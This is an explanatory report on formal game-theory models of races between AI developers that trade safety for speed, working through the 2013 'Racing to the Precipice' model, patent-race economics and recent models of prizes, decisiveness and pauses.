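# Assumed and argued premises in formal models of a winner-take-all AI race

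## What an AI race model assumes and where an assumption can come from

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which developers of artificial intelligence choose how much safety to give up in order to finish first. The developers may be companies, research teams or states. The models belong to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In many of them, competing developers cut corners on safety even though they would all prefer that everyone took care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first of these models, and economists and evolutionary game theorists have since built many more.

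The conclusion bears on current policy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing the frontier, which means limiting the growth of AI capability to the rate at which safety advances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on the tools that pacing would need. One obstacle is the reasoning that the race model describes, since a firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. That same month, six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that the labs in its model race just as fast with the accord as without it,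 because the accord sets no limit on speed and leaves the rewards for speed unchanged. How far to believe that finding depends on the model's assumptions.

### The race to the bottom as a payoff table

A game consists of players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome, averaged over chance events.

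In this example, which uses invented numbers, two equally capable developers, A and B, can each be careful or hasty. Success is worth 100 to whichever finishes first and nothing to the other. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Careful work never ends in disaster, but if a hasty developer wins, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

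| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| **A is hasty** | 70, 0 | 35, 35 |

When both developers are careful, each has a 50 percent chance of winning 100, so each has an expected payoff of 50. If only one is hasty, it is certain to win and avoids disaster 70 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is 70. When both are hasty, each has a 50 percent chance of getting that 70, so each has an expected payoff of 35.

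If B is careful, A gets 70 from haste and 50 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 35 from haste and nothing from care. So A does better by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 35 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had been careful. Mutual haste is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual care is not an equilibrium here, because either developer could gain 20 by switching to haste.

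This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. A player does best by defecting alone (70 in the table), next best when both cooperate (50), worse when both defect (35), and worst by cooperating alone (0).

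Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the same trap among companies as a race to the bottom on safety. If every company trades safety for speed, each holds about the same place in the race as it would have otherwise, but all of them are building riskier systems. Likewise, in the table, A's chance of finishing first is one half whether both sides take care or both rush, and rushing only adds the 30 percent risk.

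A table with two choices simplifies a good deal, because teams can cut safety by degrees. Armstrong and his co-authors describe teams making successive small cuts as each responds to the others. A single round is also a pessimistic assumption. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward restraint and punish its absence, which is why Askell and colleagues warn that one-shot games are more likely to make the problem look too hard than too easy.

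### The premises behind the table

A and B are hasty because of three premises, not the logic of equilibrium alone, and each premise can be changed.

A winner-take-all prize gives nearly all the value to the first to succeed and nearly none to the others. Corner-cutting depends on it because a developer that loses little by coming second has little reason to run risks to come first. Suppose the loser kept half the value, 50, whenever the winner succeeded safely. If both developers were careful, each would get 75, and neither would want to rush because doing so alone would bring only 70. Both rushing would still be an equilibrium, since a careful developer facing a hasty rival would get 35 but could get 52.5 by rushing too. The game would then be a trust dilemma, with one good equilibrium and one bad one, and the players' problem would be whether they could rely on each other. *The Manhattan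 Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would be so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement over which game applies is about the payoffs. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a key issue is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, because worry about that could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

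The safety-speed tradeoff is the premise that more safety work means slower progress toward winning. Without it, haste has no advantage. If A and B each had an even chance of finishing first whatever they chose, care would yield 50 and haste 35 against either kind of rival, so both would be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a common name for the slowdown from safety work, the "alignment tax".

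Readers are most likely to miss the premise about what rivals know of each other's capability, because it is built into the table, where A and B are level and both know it. A developer that knew it was far enough ahead to win while taking care would do so and collect the full 100, so how much safety a developer gives up depends on what it knows about its lead. Information is private when each developer knows only its own capability and public when every developer knows all capabilities. It is hard to guess which is safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, more knowledge generally raises the danger, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

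Nearly all of these models also assume that developers pick whatever maximises their own expected payoff. Askell and colleagues treat companies as caring only about profit. They call this "clearly an abstraction" but keep it as a worst case, because they think a company's other motives mostly push it toward caution. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if the firms in their model counted any of society's losses as their own.

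*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such a game. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a Safe move, worth one step, and an Unsafe move, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves built up a private risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A pure maximiser has more reason to hold back at 90 percent than at 60, yet the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often. In a later, exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so, and also when they had fallen behind. Participants in an experiment differ greatly from the board of an AI company, so this evidence is modest, but it does count against treating the maximiser as a description of how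 people race.

The other background assumption is that disaster harms everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set every firm's payoff after a disaster to zero. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. Under this assumption, a careful developer that loses to a hasty one still suffers any catastrophe the winner causes, so its own care does not protect it. Some models drop the assumption. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety, as it did in the experiment just described.

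### Four sources of an assumption

A modeller can take each of these premises from one of four sources. A family that has just bought a house faces the same choice when it needs a monthly figure for winter heating.

A stipulated assumption is a premise adopted without an argument that it holds for AI. *To regulate or not* introduces the safety-speed tradeoff this way. Safe participants pay a cost *c* > 0 that unsafe participants avoid, and unsafe participants advance at a speed *s* > 1, compared with a speed of 1 for safe participants. Stipulating this is acceptable because a baseline model has to start somewhere and readers can see exactly what was assumed.

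A family can work out its heating bill from the floor area, the insulation and the price of gas. A derived assumption is supported in the same way, by a chain of reasoning that starts from a stated feature of AI.

An assumption can also be borrowed from another setting. For race models, the nearest source is the patent race, in which firms compete to invent something first. Patent law gives the successful applicant an exclusive right, so a winner-take-all prize is a reasonable description there. Anyone who applies that prize to AI has to identify something that excludes rivals as a patent does. Borrowing the mathematics needs less justification. Fudenberg and Koh work in the same tradition of research-race models, and they add a common disaster hazard that the earlier models lacked.

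A fitted assumption is a parameter value chosen so that the model reproduces a target set in advance. A family does the same when it settles on a household budget of 1,500 a month, finds that everything else comes to 1,300, and puts heating down as 200. Gan is unusually open about this and labels each input as assumed, imposed, fitted or taken from a scenario. One fitted input is the sensitivity of the contest, meaning how much a lab improves its odds of the prize by arriving earlier. Gan first imposes the result that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research. At that pace, an extra month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, the total danger added up over the period, by 0.083. The labs' impatience and the fact that each bears only part of the danger it creates explain only 0.0075 of the reduction they forgo by not delaying. Gan sets the sensitivity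 so that the contest explains the rest.

The labs' speed is therefore not evidence that the contest is strong, because the speed was an input. A fit can still fail, which is informative. Gan's model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If that period lasts less than about 13 months, no sensitivity reproduces the 50 percent.

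### What counts as derived

This report calls a premise "derived" only if someone names a feature of AI and explains, in steps that could turn out false, how that feature leads to the term in the model. The standard is this strict because almost every modeller gives some reason for almost every premise.

Askell and colleagues argue for the safety-speed tradeoff. Responsible development requires data curation, testing and research into social effects, and a company could have spent the same resources on building a less constrained system sooner. They conclude that responsible development takes more time and money. They also note that this argument holds only if money spent on safety adds less to speed than the other available investments would. The premise could fail if early testing caught faults that would otherwise take months of rework.

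*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two rival states and includes a line headed "Justification" for each main variable. One variable is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). Its justification is that including it lets the model distinguish a cooperative race from an adversarial one. That is a good reason to include the variable, but it doesn't support any particular value. The paper doesn't claim a single value and shows results at both 1 and 0.7.

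Roussel and colleagues give a racing state a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and base the number on large surveys of AI researchers. The surveys make this figure harder to classify than a bare stipulation. It still fails the test, because a survey records what researchers believe without showing how a feature of AI leads to the number.

### Whether a premise was argued for, and whether it is true

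Whether a premise is argued for is a separate question from whether it is true. A family that guesses its heating will cost 200 may be right, while a family that calculates the cost may be wrong because it overlooked a broken boiler. *To regulate or not* assumes rather than argues that unsafe developers move faster, and the assumption may well be correct.

Askell and colleagues' own paper contains the opposite case, a premise that is argued for but may be false. They give reasons to expect an advantage for the first company to develop a given kind of AI: it can keep its methods secret or patent them, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent before others do. But they grant that the advantage may not exist. Latecomers can build on the leader's research and know more about the market and the rules when they enter. Some management research finds that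 the benefits of coming late often outweigh those of coming first. They therefore present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, not as a prediction.

A reader who knows where a premise came from knows where to look for problems. If the premise is derived, the reader can check the steps. If it is borrowed, the reader can ask whether whatever made it true in the old setting also exists in AI, and if it is fitted, where the target came from. If it is stipulated, there is nothing to check in the paper that posits it. The argument for it, if anyone has made one, may be in a different kind of work. For example, Fudenberg and Koh list Askell and colleagues among those who analyse AI competition without a formal model.

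## The first AI race model, step by step

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Racing to the Precipice* as an eight-page technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI and Society* published a version in 2016. The paper represents the three premises behind the race to the bottom with a few symbols. Most of the mathematics is school algebra, so a reader can trace each result to the assumption that produces it.

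### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* developers compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it would build AI if it took no precautions. Each capability is drawn independently at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each developer then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.

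The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety counts, because a developer that skimps on safety and builds a disastrous AI first has, by definition, won. A developer gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a developer doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a developer regards a rival's success as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

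The prize therefore enters the model through *e*. The minus sign in *c* − *s* represents the safety-speed tradeoff, since each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. How much this affects who wins depends on µ. When µ is 1, going from no precautions to full ones lowers the score by as much as the gap between the most and least capable possible developers. When µ is 10, it lowers the score by only a tenth of that gap, so skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. The third premise, about information, is what each developer knows about capabilities when it picks *s*. Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three cases: nobody knows any capability, each developer knows only its own, and everyone knows everyone's.

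A pair of developers will serve as an example throughout. A has capability 0.8, B has capability 0.5, and µ is 1.

### When nobody knows any capability

If no developer knows even its own capability, they all face the same decision, so the natural equilibrium to look for is one where they all choose the same *s*. To find it, suppose one developer cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, while the others keep theirs at *s*.

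The cut raises the developer's score by ε, so the developer overtakes its best rival if that rival was ahead by less than ε. The chance of this is about ε/µ, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth *s* to the developer, and a win by an equally safe rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so turning a loss into a win gains it the difference, *es*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore *es* × ε/µ.

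Against that, the developer might have won anyway. The chance of that is 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

*es*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every developer chooses full safety.

With two developers, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives *s* = 1/2. If both started at 0.8, a developer that cut safety by 0.01 would gain about 0.008 and lose 0.005, so it would make the cut. At 0.3, it would gain 0.003 and lose 0.005, so it would add safety instead. The gain and loss are equal only at 0.5. Each developer then has an even chance of winning and an even chance of success if it wins, for an expected payoff of 1/4. If both took full precautions, each would expect 1/2.

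### When each developer knows only its own capability

A developer that knows its capability, *x*, can base its safety level on it, so its choice becomes a function, *s*(*x*). Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable developer ends up with a higher score, since otherwise, they point out, a developer would benefit from destroying part of its own capability. The most capable developer therefore always wins. With two developers, one with capability *x* wins if its rival's capability is below *x*, which has probability *x*/µ.

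The expected loss from a safety cut of ε is now ε × *x*/µ, the extra risk times the chance that the developer would have won without the cut. A weak developer seldom wins, so it loses little by cutting safety.

The gain is larger than before, because scores now lie closer together than capabilities do. Suppose safety rises by *k* for each extra unit of capability. Score then rises by only 1 − *k*, and a cut of ε overtakes every rival within ε/(1 − *k*) of capability. At *k* = 1/2, for example, a cut of 0.01 carries a developer past rivals up to 0.02 more capable than itself. The gain from the cut is *es* × ε/((1 − *k*)µ). Setting it equal to the loss, with *s* = *kx*, leaves

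*ek*/(1 − *k*) = 1, so *k* = 1/(1 + *e*)

With *n* developers, each has *n* − 1 rivals to overtake, so *e*(*n* − 1) replaces *e* in this balance. That gives the published formula, *s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1.

At *e* = 1, A chooses a safety level of 0.4 and B chooses 0.25. A wins by 0.4 to 0.25, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. If neither had known its own capability, both would have chosen 0.5 and the chance of disaster would have been 50 percent. Even a developer with the maximum capability of 1 would choose only 0.5, so at these settings learning its own capability never makes a developer more careful.

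### When everyone knows everything

Now A knows that it leads B by 0.3. Call the lead Δ. If A chooses safety *s*, B can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth at most *s* − Δ to B, while letting A win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. B is content to lose as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

So Δ/*e*, capped at 1, is the highest safety level A can choose without tempting B to overtake. With *e* = 1, that level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

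The 2013 report gives only the laggard's side of the argument. It leaves open why A could not be a little safer, given that both choose at the same moment. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) supplies the leader's side. It studies a more general race in which the higher score only makes victory more likely, then increases decisiveness until the higher score wins for certain. In that limit, A's safety is Δ/*e*, as in the original, and B's is (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, which makes their scores equal. In the example, B takes no precautions and both scores are 0.5. A wins the tie, but would lose the race if it were even slightly safer.

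Public knowledge makes some races safer and others more dangerous. If B's capability were 0.1 instead of 0.5, A could choose a safety level of 0.7, and the chance of disaster would be 30 percent. If B's capability were 0.7, the chance of disaster would be 90 percent. Under private information, A would choose a safety level of 0.4 in both cases because it would not know B's capability.

### Disaster probabilities for two developers

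The figures in the table are averages over every possible pair of capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues plot their results as curves, so these figures were calculated from their formulas.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5/9 (56%) | 5/12 (42%) |
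| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3/16 (19%) | 11/48 (23%) |

The first row is easy to check by hand. With µ = 1, the more capable of two developers has an average capability of 2/3 and an average lead of 1/3. The winner's safety is half its capability under private information, and equals its lead under public information at *e* = 1. Both average 1/3, so the chance of disaster is 2/3 in either case.

Weakening the safety-speed tradeoff, by moving from the first row to the second, lowers the risk in every column. At the other extreme, as µ approaches 0, all three formulas give no precautions, because even the smallest cut in safety is enough to overtake any rival. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research toward approaches where taking risks gains little speed.

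Making the prize less lopsided, by moving from the first row to the third, also helps, but how much depends on what information the developers have. With no information or public information, halving *e* does exactly as much as doubling µ, because those two formulas depend only on the ratio of µ to *e*. Under private information, halving *e* lowers the risk only from 67 to 56 percent, because the denominator for two developers is 1 + *e*, which falls only from 2 to 1.5.

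That difference also explains why public information can be safer than private. When *e* drops from 1 to 0.5, a leader that knows its rival's capability can double its safety for the same lead, while one that knows only its own capability raises its safety by a third. With A at 0.8, B at 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 40 percent with public information and 47 percent with private information.

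Low enmity alone does not make public information safer. In the bottom row, *e* is still 0.5 but µ is 2, and public information is more dangerous than private. At that level of enmity, the switch happens when µ reaches 5/3. Armstrong and colleagues explain that with private information, a winner takes large risks only if its own capability is low, which means that every developer was weak. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are. For two developers, as µ grows, the probability that both are weak falls as 1/µ², while the probability that they are close falls only as 1/µ. At *e* = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 1.3 percent with private information and about 9.7 percent with public information.

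The abstract states the finding on information more broadly, claiming that danger increases the more developers know about each other's capabilities and their own. Moving from no knowledge to some fits this claim, since the first column is never worse than the others. Moving from private to public knowledge can raise or lower the danger, as the body of the paper acknowledges for low µ and low *e*.

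### Why the risk stops falling at one third

In this model, reducing enmity always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology and merging projects.

Under the private formula, that advice helps only up to a point. For two developers with µ = 1, safety is *x*/(1 + *e*), which approaches *x* as *e* shrinks toward 0. The more capable developer has an average capability of 2/3, so the chance of disaster approaches 1/3. This is surprising, because developers with almost no enmity hardly care who wins and all want to avoid a disaster, so one would expect them to be almost perfectly safe.

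The developers don't choose more safety because the extra care could lose them the race. Take *e* = 0.01. A, with capability 0.8, chooses a safety of about 0.792, and B, with 0.5, chooses about 0.495. Their scores are roughly 0.008 and 0.005. If A raised its safety to 0.8, its score would fall to 0 and B would win, which would lower the probability of success from 0.792 to 0.495. A doesn't know B's capability, but it faces the same problem with every weaker rival it might have, and so does B.

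At exactly *e* = 0, it is an equilibrium for every developer to take full precautions, alongside the equilibrium that leaves a one-third risk. With full precautions, everyone is sure of a payoff of 1, the highest in the game, so nobody can gain by changing.

Any enmity above zero destroys the safe equilibrium, starting with the weakest developers. Suppose both developers are at full safety and *e* = 0.01. A developer that cuts safety by ε gains 0.01 × ε and loses ε times its chance of winning anyway, which here equals its capability. Cutting therefore benefits only developers with capability below 0.01, or one in a hundred. But once those developers would cut, a slightly stronger one would lose to them if it stayed fully safe, and the AI would come from a less careful rival. So it cuts as well, to stay ahead, and the same reasoning applies to each stronger developer in turn, up to the most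 capable.

Goodwill alone is therefore not enough when capabilities are hidden. Openness would reduce the risk more. At *e* = 0.01 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is about 34 percent with private information and about 1 percent with public information. An agreement on a safety level would also help if developers could hold each other to it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to share what they know when µ and enmity are low. They also suggest agreements that would move developers away from the equilibrium.

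### Where the premises come from

The results depend on the premise that careless development makes a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues cite work on why AI could be dangerous and on how to control it, but they set that work aside and explicitly say they will "simply assume" a definite probability of disaster that goes up as precautions go down.

Their support for the prize is a little stronger. The report refers to arguments that the first true AIs would be extremely powerful, citing the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could go on to design still better ones. This argument does reason from a feature of AI, although the report doesn't set out the steps. It also supports less than the model needs, because an enormously powerful AI could still leave rivals with plenty if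 they had access to it or soon caught up. The argument doesn't give a value for *e*, and the report doesn't choose one, so a winner-take-all prize remains one of many possible settings of the model.

The value of *e* depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as on the prize, because it compares losing with disaster. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −9. Adding 9 to each value and dividing by 10 puts them on the model's scale, where disaster is 0 and winning is 1. Losing becomes 0.9, so *e* is 0.1. The winner still takes the entire prize, but enmity is low because disaster is so much worse than losing. Roussel and colleagues call the model foundational but criticise it and change it in two ways. They replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing, and they let a catastrophe be worse than losing to a rival. The original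 model can already handle the second change through a lower *e*. It can't represent a developer that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win, because that would need an *e* above 1, which the report leaves aside.

The report gives no argument or citation for the score, *c* − *s*, though the formula assumes that a given increase in safety slows a strong developer exactly as much as a weak one, and that the last precaution slows a team as much as the first. Much depends on how this tradeoff is formulated. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes safety precautions as a penalty on a team's performance. *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on the book, notes that, taken literally, this would mean nobody ever invested in safety, even without competition. Teams need some benefit from safety to invest in it. In the 2013 model, safety raises the winner's chance of success,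 which is why the formulas give partial safety rather than zero in most cases.

In the same post, the policy researcher Miles Brundage questions whether the score should subtract safety from capability. He suggests that the two might support each other if the field turned toward AI that works alongside people for long periods. Customers might also reward careful firms, which the score leaves out. One participant replied that such cases hardly matter, because effort should go to cases where incentives discourage safety. That may be a good reason to study those cases, but it isn't evidence that incentives actually do discourage safety.

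The premise that looks least plausible, that a developer might not know its own capability, has the best argument behind it. A footnote in *Racing to the Precipice* argues briefly that people and organisations know what resources and knowledge they have, but not how hard AI is or which routes lead there, so they don't know how capable they are of building it. This argument is tied to the state of AI research in 2013 and weakens as the route to advanced AI becomes clearer. Emery-Xu and colleagues, writing ten years later, treat complete ignorance as a lower bound, since real states probably have at least some idea of how to build a new technology. They consider private knowledge closer to real races, which often involve guarded state secrets. *Racing to the Precipice* presents its private and public scenarios for comparison, without a similar argument for either.

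Very little in the model is specific to AI. Armstrong and colleagues also offer it for other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. EA Forum's *AI race*, a topic page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, likewise says that the model fits any technology where the first developer gets a disproportionate reward and developers can gain speed by relaxing safety. The model cannot establish whether AI is such a technology.

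### How far the defence of simplicity goes

In another footnote, Armstrong and colleagues list possible refinements that their model leaves out: imprecise information about capability, levels of enmity that vary between pairs of developers, uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes, and a process that unfolds over time. The last would matter a good deal, because developers in the model choose their safety level once and cannot raise it when their own system starts to look dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights."

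This is fair for some of the results. In the model, fiercer competition and a larger reward for skimping both increase the risk. The report says this matches intuition, and the formulas show how the two effects combine. The one-third limit is also useful, because few people would have guessed it from the premises. Brundage is more reserved in *Superintelligence 28*. He thinks the model is probably too simple to fit reality and is mainly valuable for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

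The finding on information is the most surprising result and needs the most caution. It depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call a strong assumption. When they allow for luck, so that a small lead no longer guarantees victory, public information can become safer than private information even at high enmity. The abstract of Armstrong and colleagues' 2016 journal version is more careful than the original, adding that the results point toward safer development "should these results persist in more realistic models."

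This finding calls for caution because people could act on it. The 2013 report suggests encouraging developers to keep their knowledge secret when capability matters a lot or enmity is high, though a footnote warns that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. An EA Forum post adds that wide awareness of the result could push rivals toward a culture of secrecy. That would be a poor outcome for friendly rivals with µ near 1, for whom the same model favors openness.

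## How the models set the winner's prize

*Racing to the Precipice* leaves the size of the winner's prize open, because enmity can take any value from 0 to 1. A modeller who wants a definite answer has to specify the prize. Economists who study patents could use the prize set by law. Roussel and colleagues treat the prize as a variable, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* lets firms change it by contract, and Gan infers how strongly it must drive labs from how fast they race.

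### A prize created by law

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled a race between identical firms that each pay for research once, at the start. A firm that spends more has a higher discovery rate, its chance per year of finishing if it has not already done so. The first to finish wins a fixed prize, *V*, and the others win nothing.

A firm's chance of finishing first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. If one firm's rate is 0.2 a year and its only rival's is 0.1, the first firm wins two times in three, and the discovery takes 3.3 years on average. When more firms join, each spends less, but the discovery comes sooner. Together the firms spend too much, because a firm that raises its spending lowers its rivals' chance of winning and doesn't take their loss into account. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed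 of R&D*, similarly found that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly above what is best for society.

Loury could assume the prize *V* without arguing for it because patent law creates such a prize. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) explain that a patent doesn't generally prevent imitation but usually makes payoffs jump at the moment of discovery. A firm that makes the discovery a day before its rival may collect the whole prize and leave the rival very little. Without the jump, a day's delay would cost roughly a day's profit, and no firm would take large risks to avoid it.

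The same prize can produce very different races. In one of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, two firms build up experience, which raises their chance of discovery at each moment, and one firm starts slightly earlier. The prize is large enough to reward one firm but not two, so both lose money on average if neither ever quits. The later firm drops out at once, even though its chance of discovering first may be almost as good as its rival's. If both stayed in, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. The leader would never quit after that, so the follower would have to. The follower can foresee this, so it saves its money by leaving at the start.

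This changes if the follower can jump ahead, for example by making a preliminary breakthrough first or because each firm sees the other's effort only after a delay. Both firms may then compete hard for a while. So even in patent races, the value of the prize doesn't determine how much a small lead is worth.

The dropping-out result does not apply to the 2013 AI model, because a developer in that model loses nothing by staying in the race and so has no reason to leave.

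### What could replace the patent

In AI, something other than a patent has to make the losers' payoffs drop when the winner finishes. Armstrong and his co-authors point to the power of the first true AI. Roussel and colleagues mention hostility between states, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly a win turns into military advantage. In Gan's model the prize is commercial leadership. A patent has a known mechanism for keeping others from getting the prize. The three models describe what the winner might get but contain no such mechanism.

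One of Gan's results shows how much the race depends on labs keeping their findings from rivals. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so each would have the same chance of commercial leadership whatever it did. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so a lab that sped up would expose its own business to all of the added danger. In the model, labs then slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan calls this an ideal form of open source and notes that real releases fall short of it, because they come with a lag, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

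### How much a loser loses and how surely a lead wins

"Winner-take-all" combines a claim about payoffs, that the loser gets almost nothing, with a claim about the contest, that whoever is ahead wins. A raffle with a single prize fits only the first claim, since trying harder doesn't help. A sprint in which second place earns 95 percent of the winner's prize money fits only the second. Few people would risk an injury for a little extra speed in either contest. The temptation to cut corners is roughly the gap between winning and losing multiplied by how much a little extra speed raises the chance of winning.

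Modellers often represent the second claim, decisiveness, with a logistic contest. For two developers,

chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where exp(*z*) means 2.718 raised to the power *z*, and *m* measures decisiveness. A developer with no lead wins half the time. A lead of 1 wins 73 percent of the time at *m* = 1 and over 99 percent of the time at *m* = 5. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the formula approaches the 2013 rule that the higher score always wins. The value of *m* means nothing without a unit for the lead, which can be months in one model and an index of capability in another.

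Changing one rule in the payoff table for developers A and B shows the effect of decisiveness by itself. The prize stays at 100 and the risk from haste stays at 30 percent, but a hasty developer now has a lead of 1 over a careful rival instead of always beating it.

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance that a hasty developer beats a careful one | Payoff from haste against a careful rival (care gives 50) | Payoff from care against a hasty rival (haste gives 35) |
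|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 69.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 73% | 51.2 | 26.9 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 43.6 | 37.8 |

At *m* = 5 the original dilemma is almost unchanged. At *m* = 1 haste has only a slightly higher payoff than care against a careful rival, and at *m* = 0.5 care is the better choice whatever the rival does. The loser still gets nothing in every row.

Gan borrows the logistic contest from the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1989 work on conflict and rent-seeking (the pursuit of gains at other people's expense), as do Roussel and colleagues. In this formula, a developer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two developers. In Loury's race it depends on the ratio, so a developer with a discovery rate of 2 against 1 wins 67 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 11 against 10 wins only 52 percent. The logistic formula would give both the same chance, because each leads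 by 1. Neither paper uses a feature of AI to justify measuring the lead as a difference.

### A variable prize and the case for a pause

Roussel and colleagues keep the two claims separate in their model, which makes it easier to see what each contributes. Two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. The Frontrunner's chance of winning follows the logistic formula, with 1/σ in place of *m*. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing also adds 0.15 to a state's lead over a pausing rival.

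If two level states have *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, then *m* equals 10. When one pauses and the other races, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent, which adds 0.32 to its expected value. But each win now carries a 15 percent chance of yielding −*C* instead of 1, which lowers its expected value by 0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + *C*). The gain and the loss are equal when *C* is about 1.6. Above that, a state does better to pause as long as its rival pauses. Losing the race is worth 0 here, so for pausing to be better, the catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as far below losing as winning is above it.

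Pausing while the rival races is harder to justify, because the pausing state will probably lose and still faces the rival's 15 percent risk. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for level states:

| Winner's advantage *W* | Decisiveness (1/σ) | *C* at which pausing pays if the rival pauses | *C* at which pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
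| 0.7 | 10 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Below the first threshold, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. Between the two thresholds, both pausing and both racing are stable, so each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other. Above the second, both states pause even without trust. Lowering *W* to 0.7 does about as much as halving decisiveness to make a mutual pause stable, but halving decisiveness does far more to make it safe for one state to begin a pause alone.

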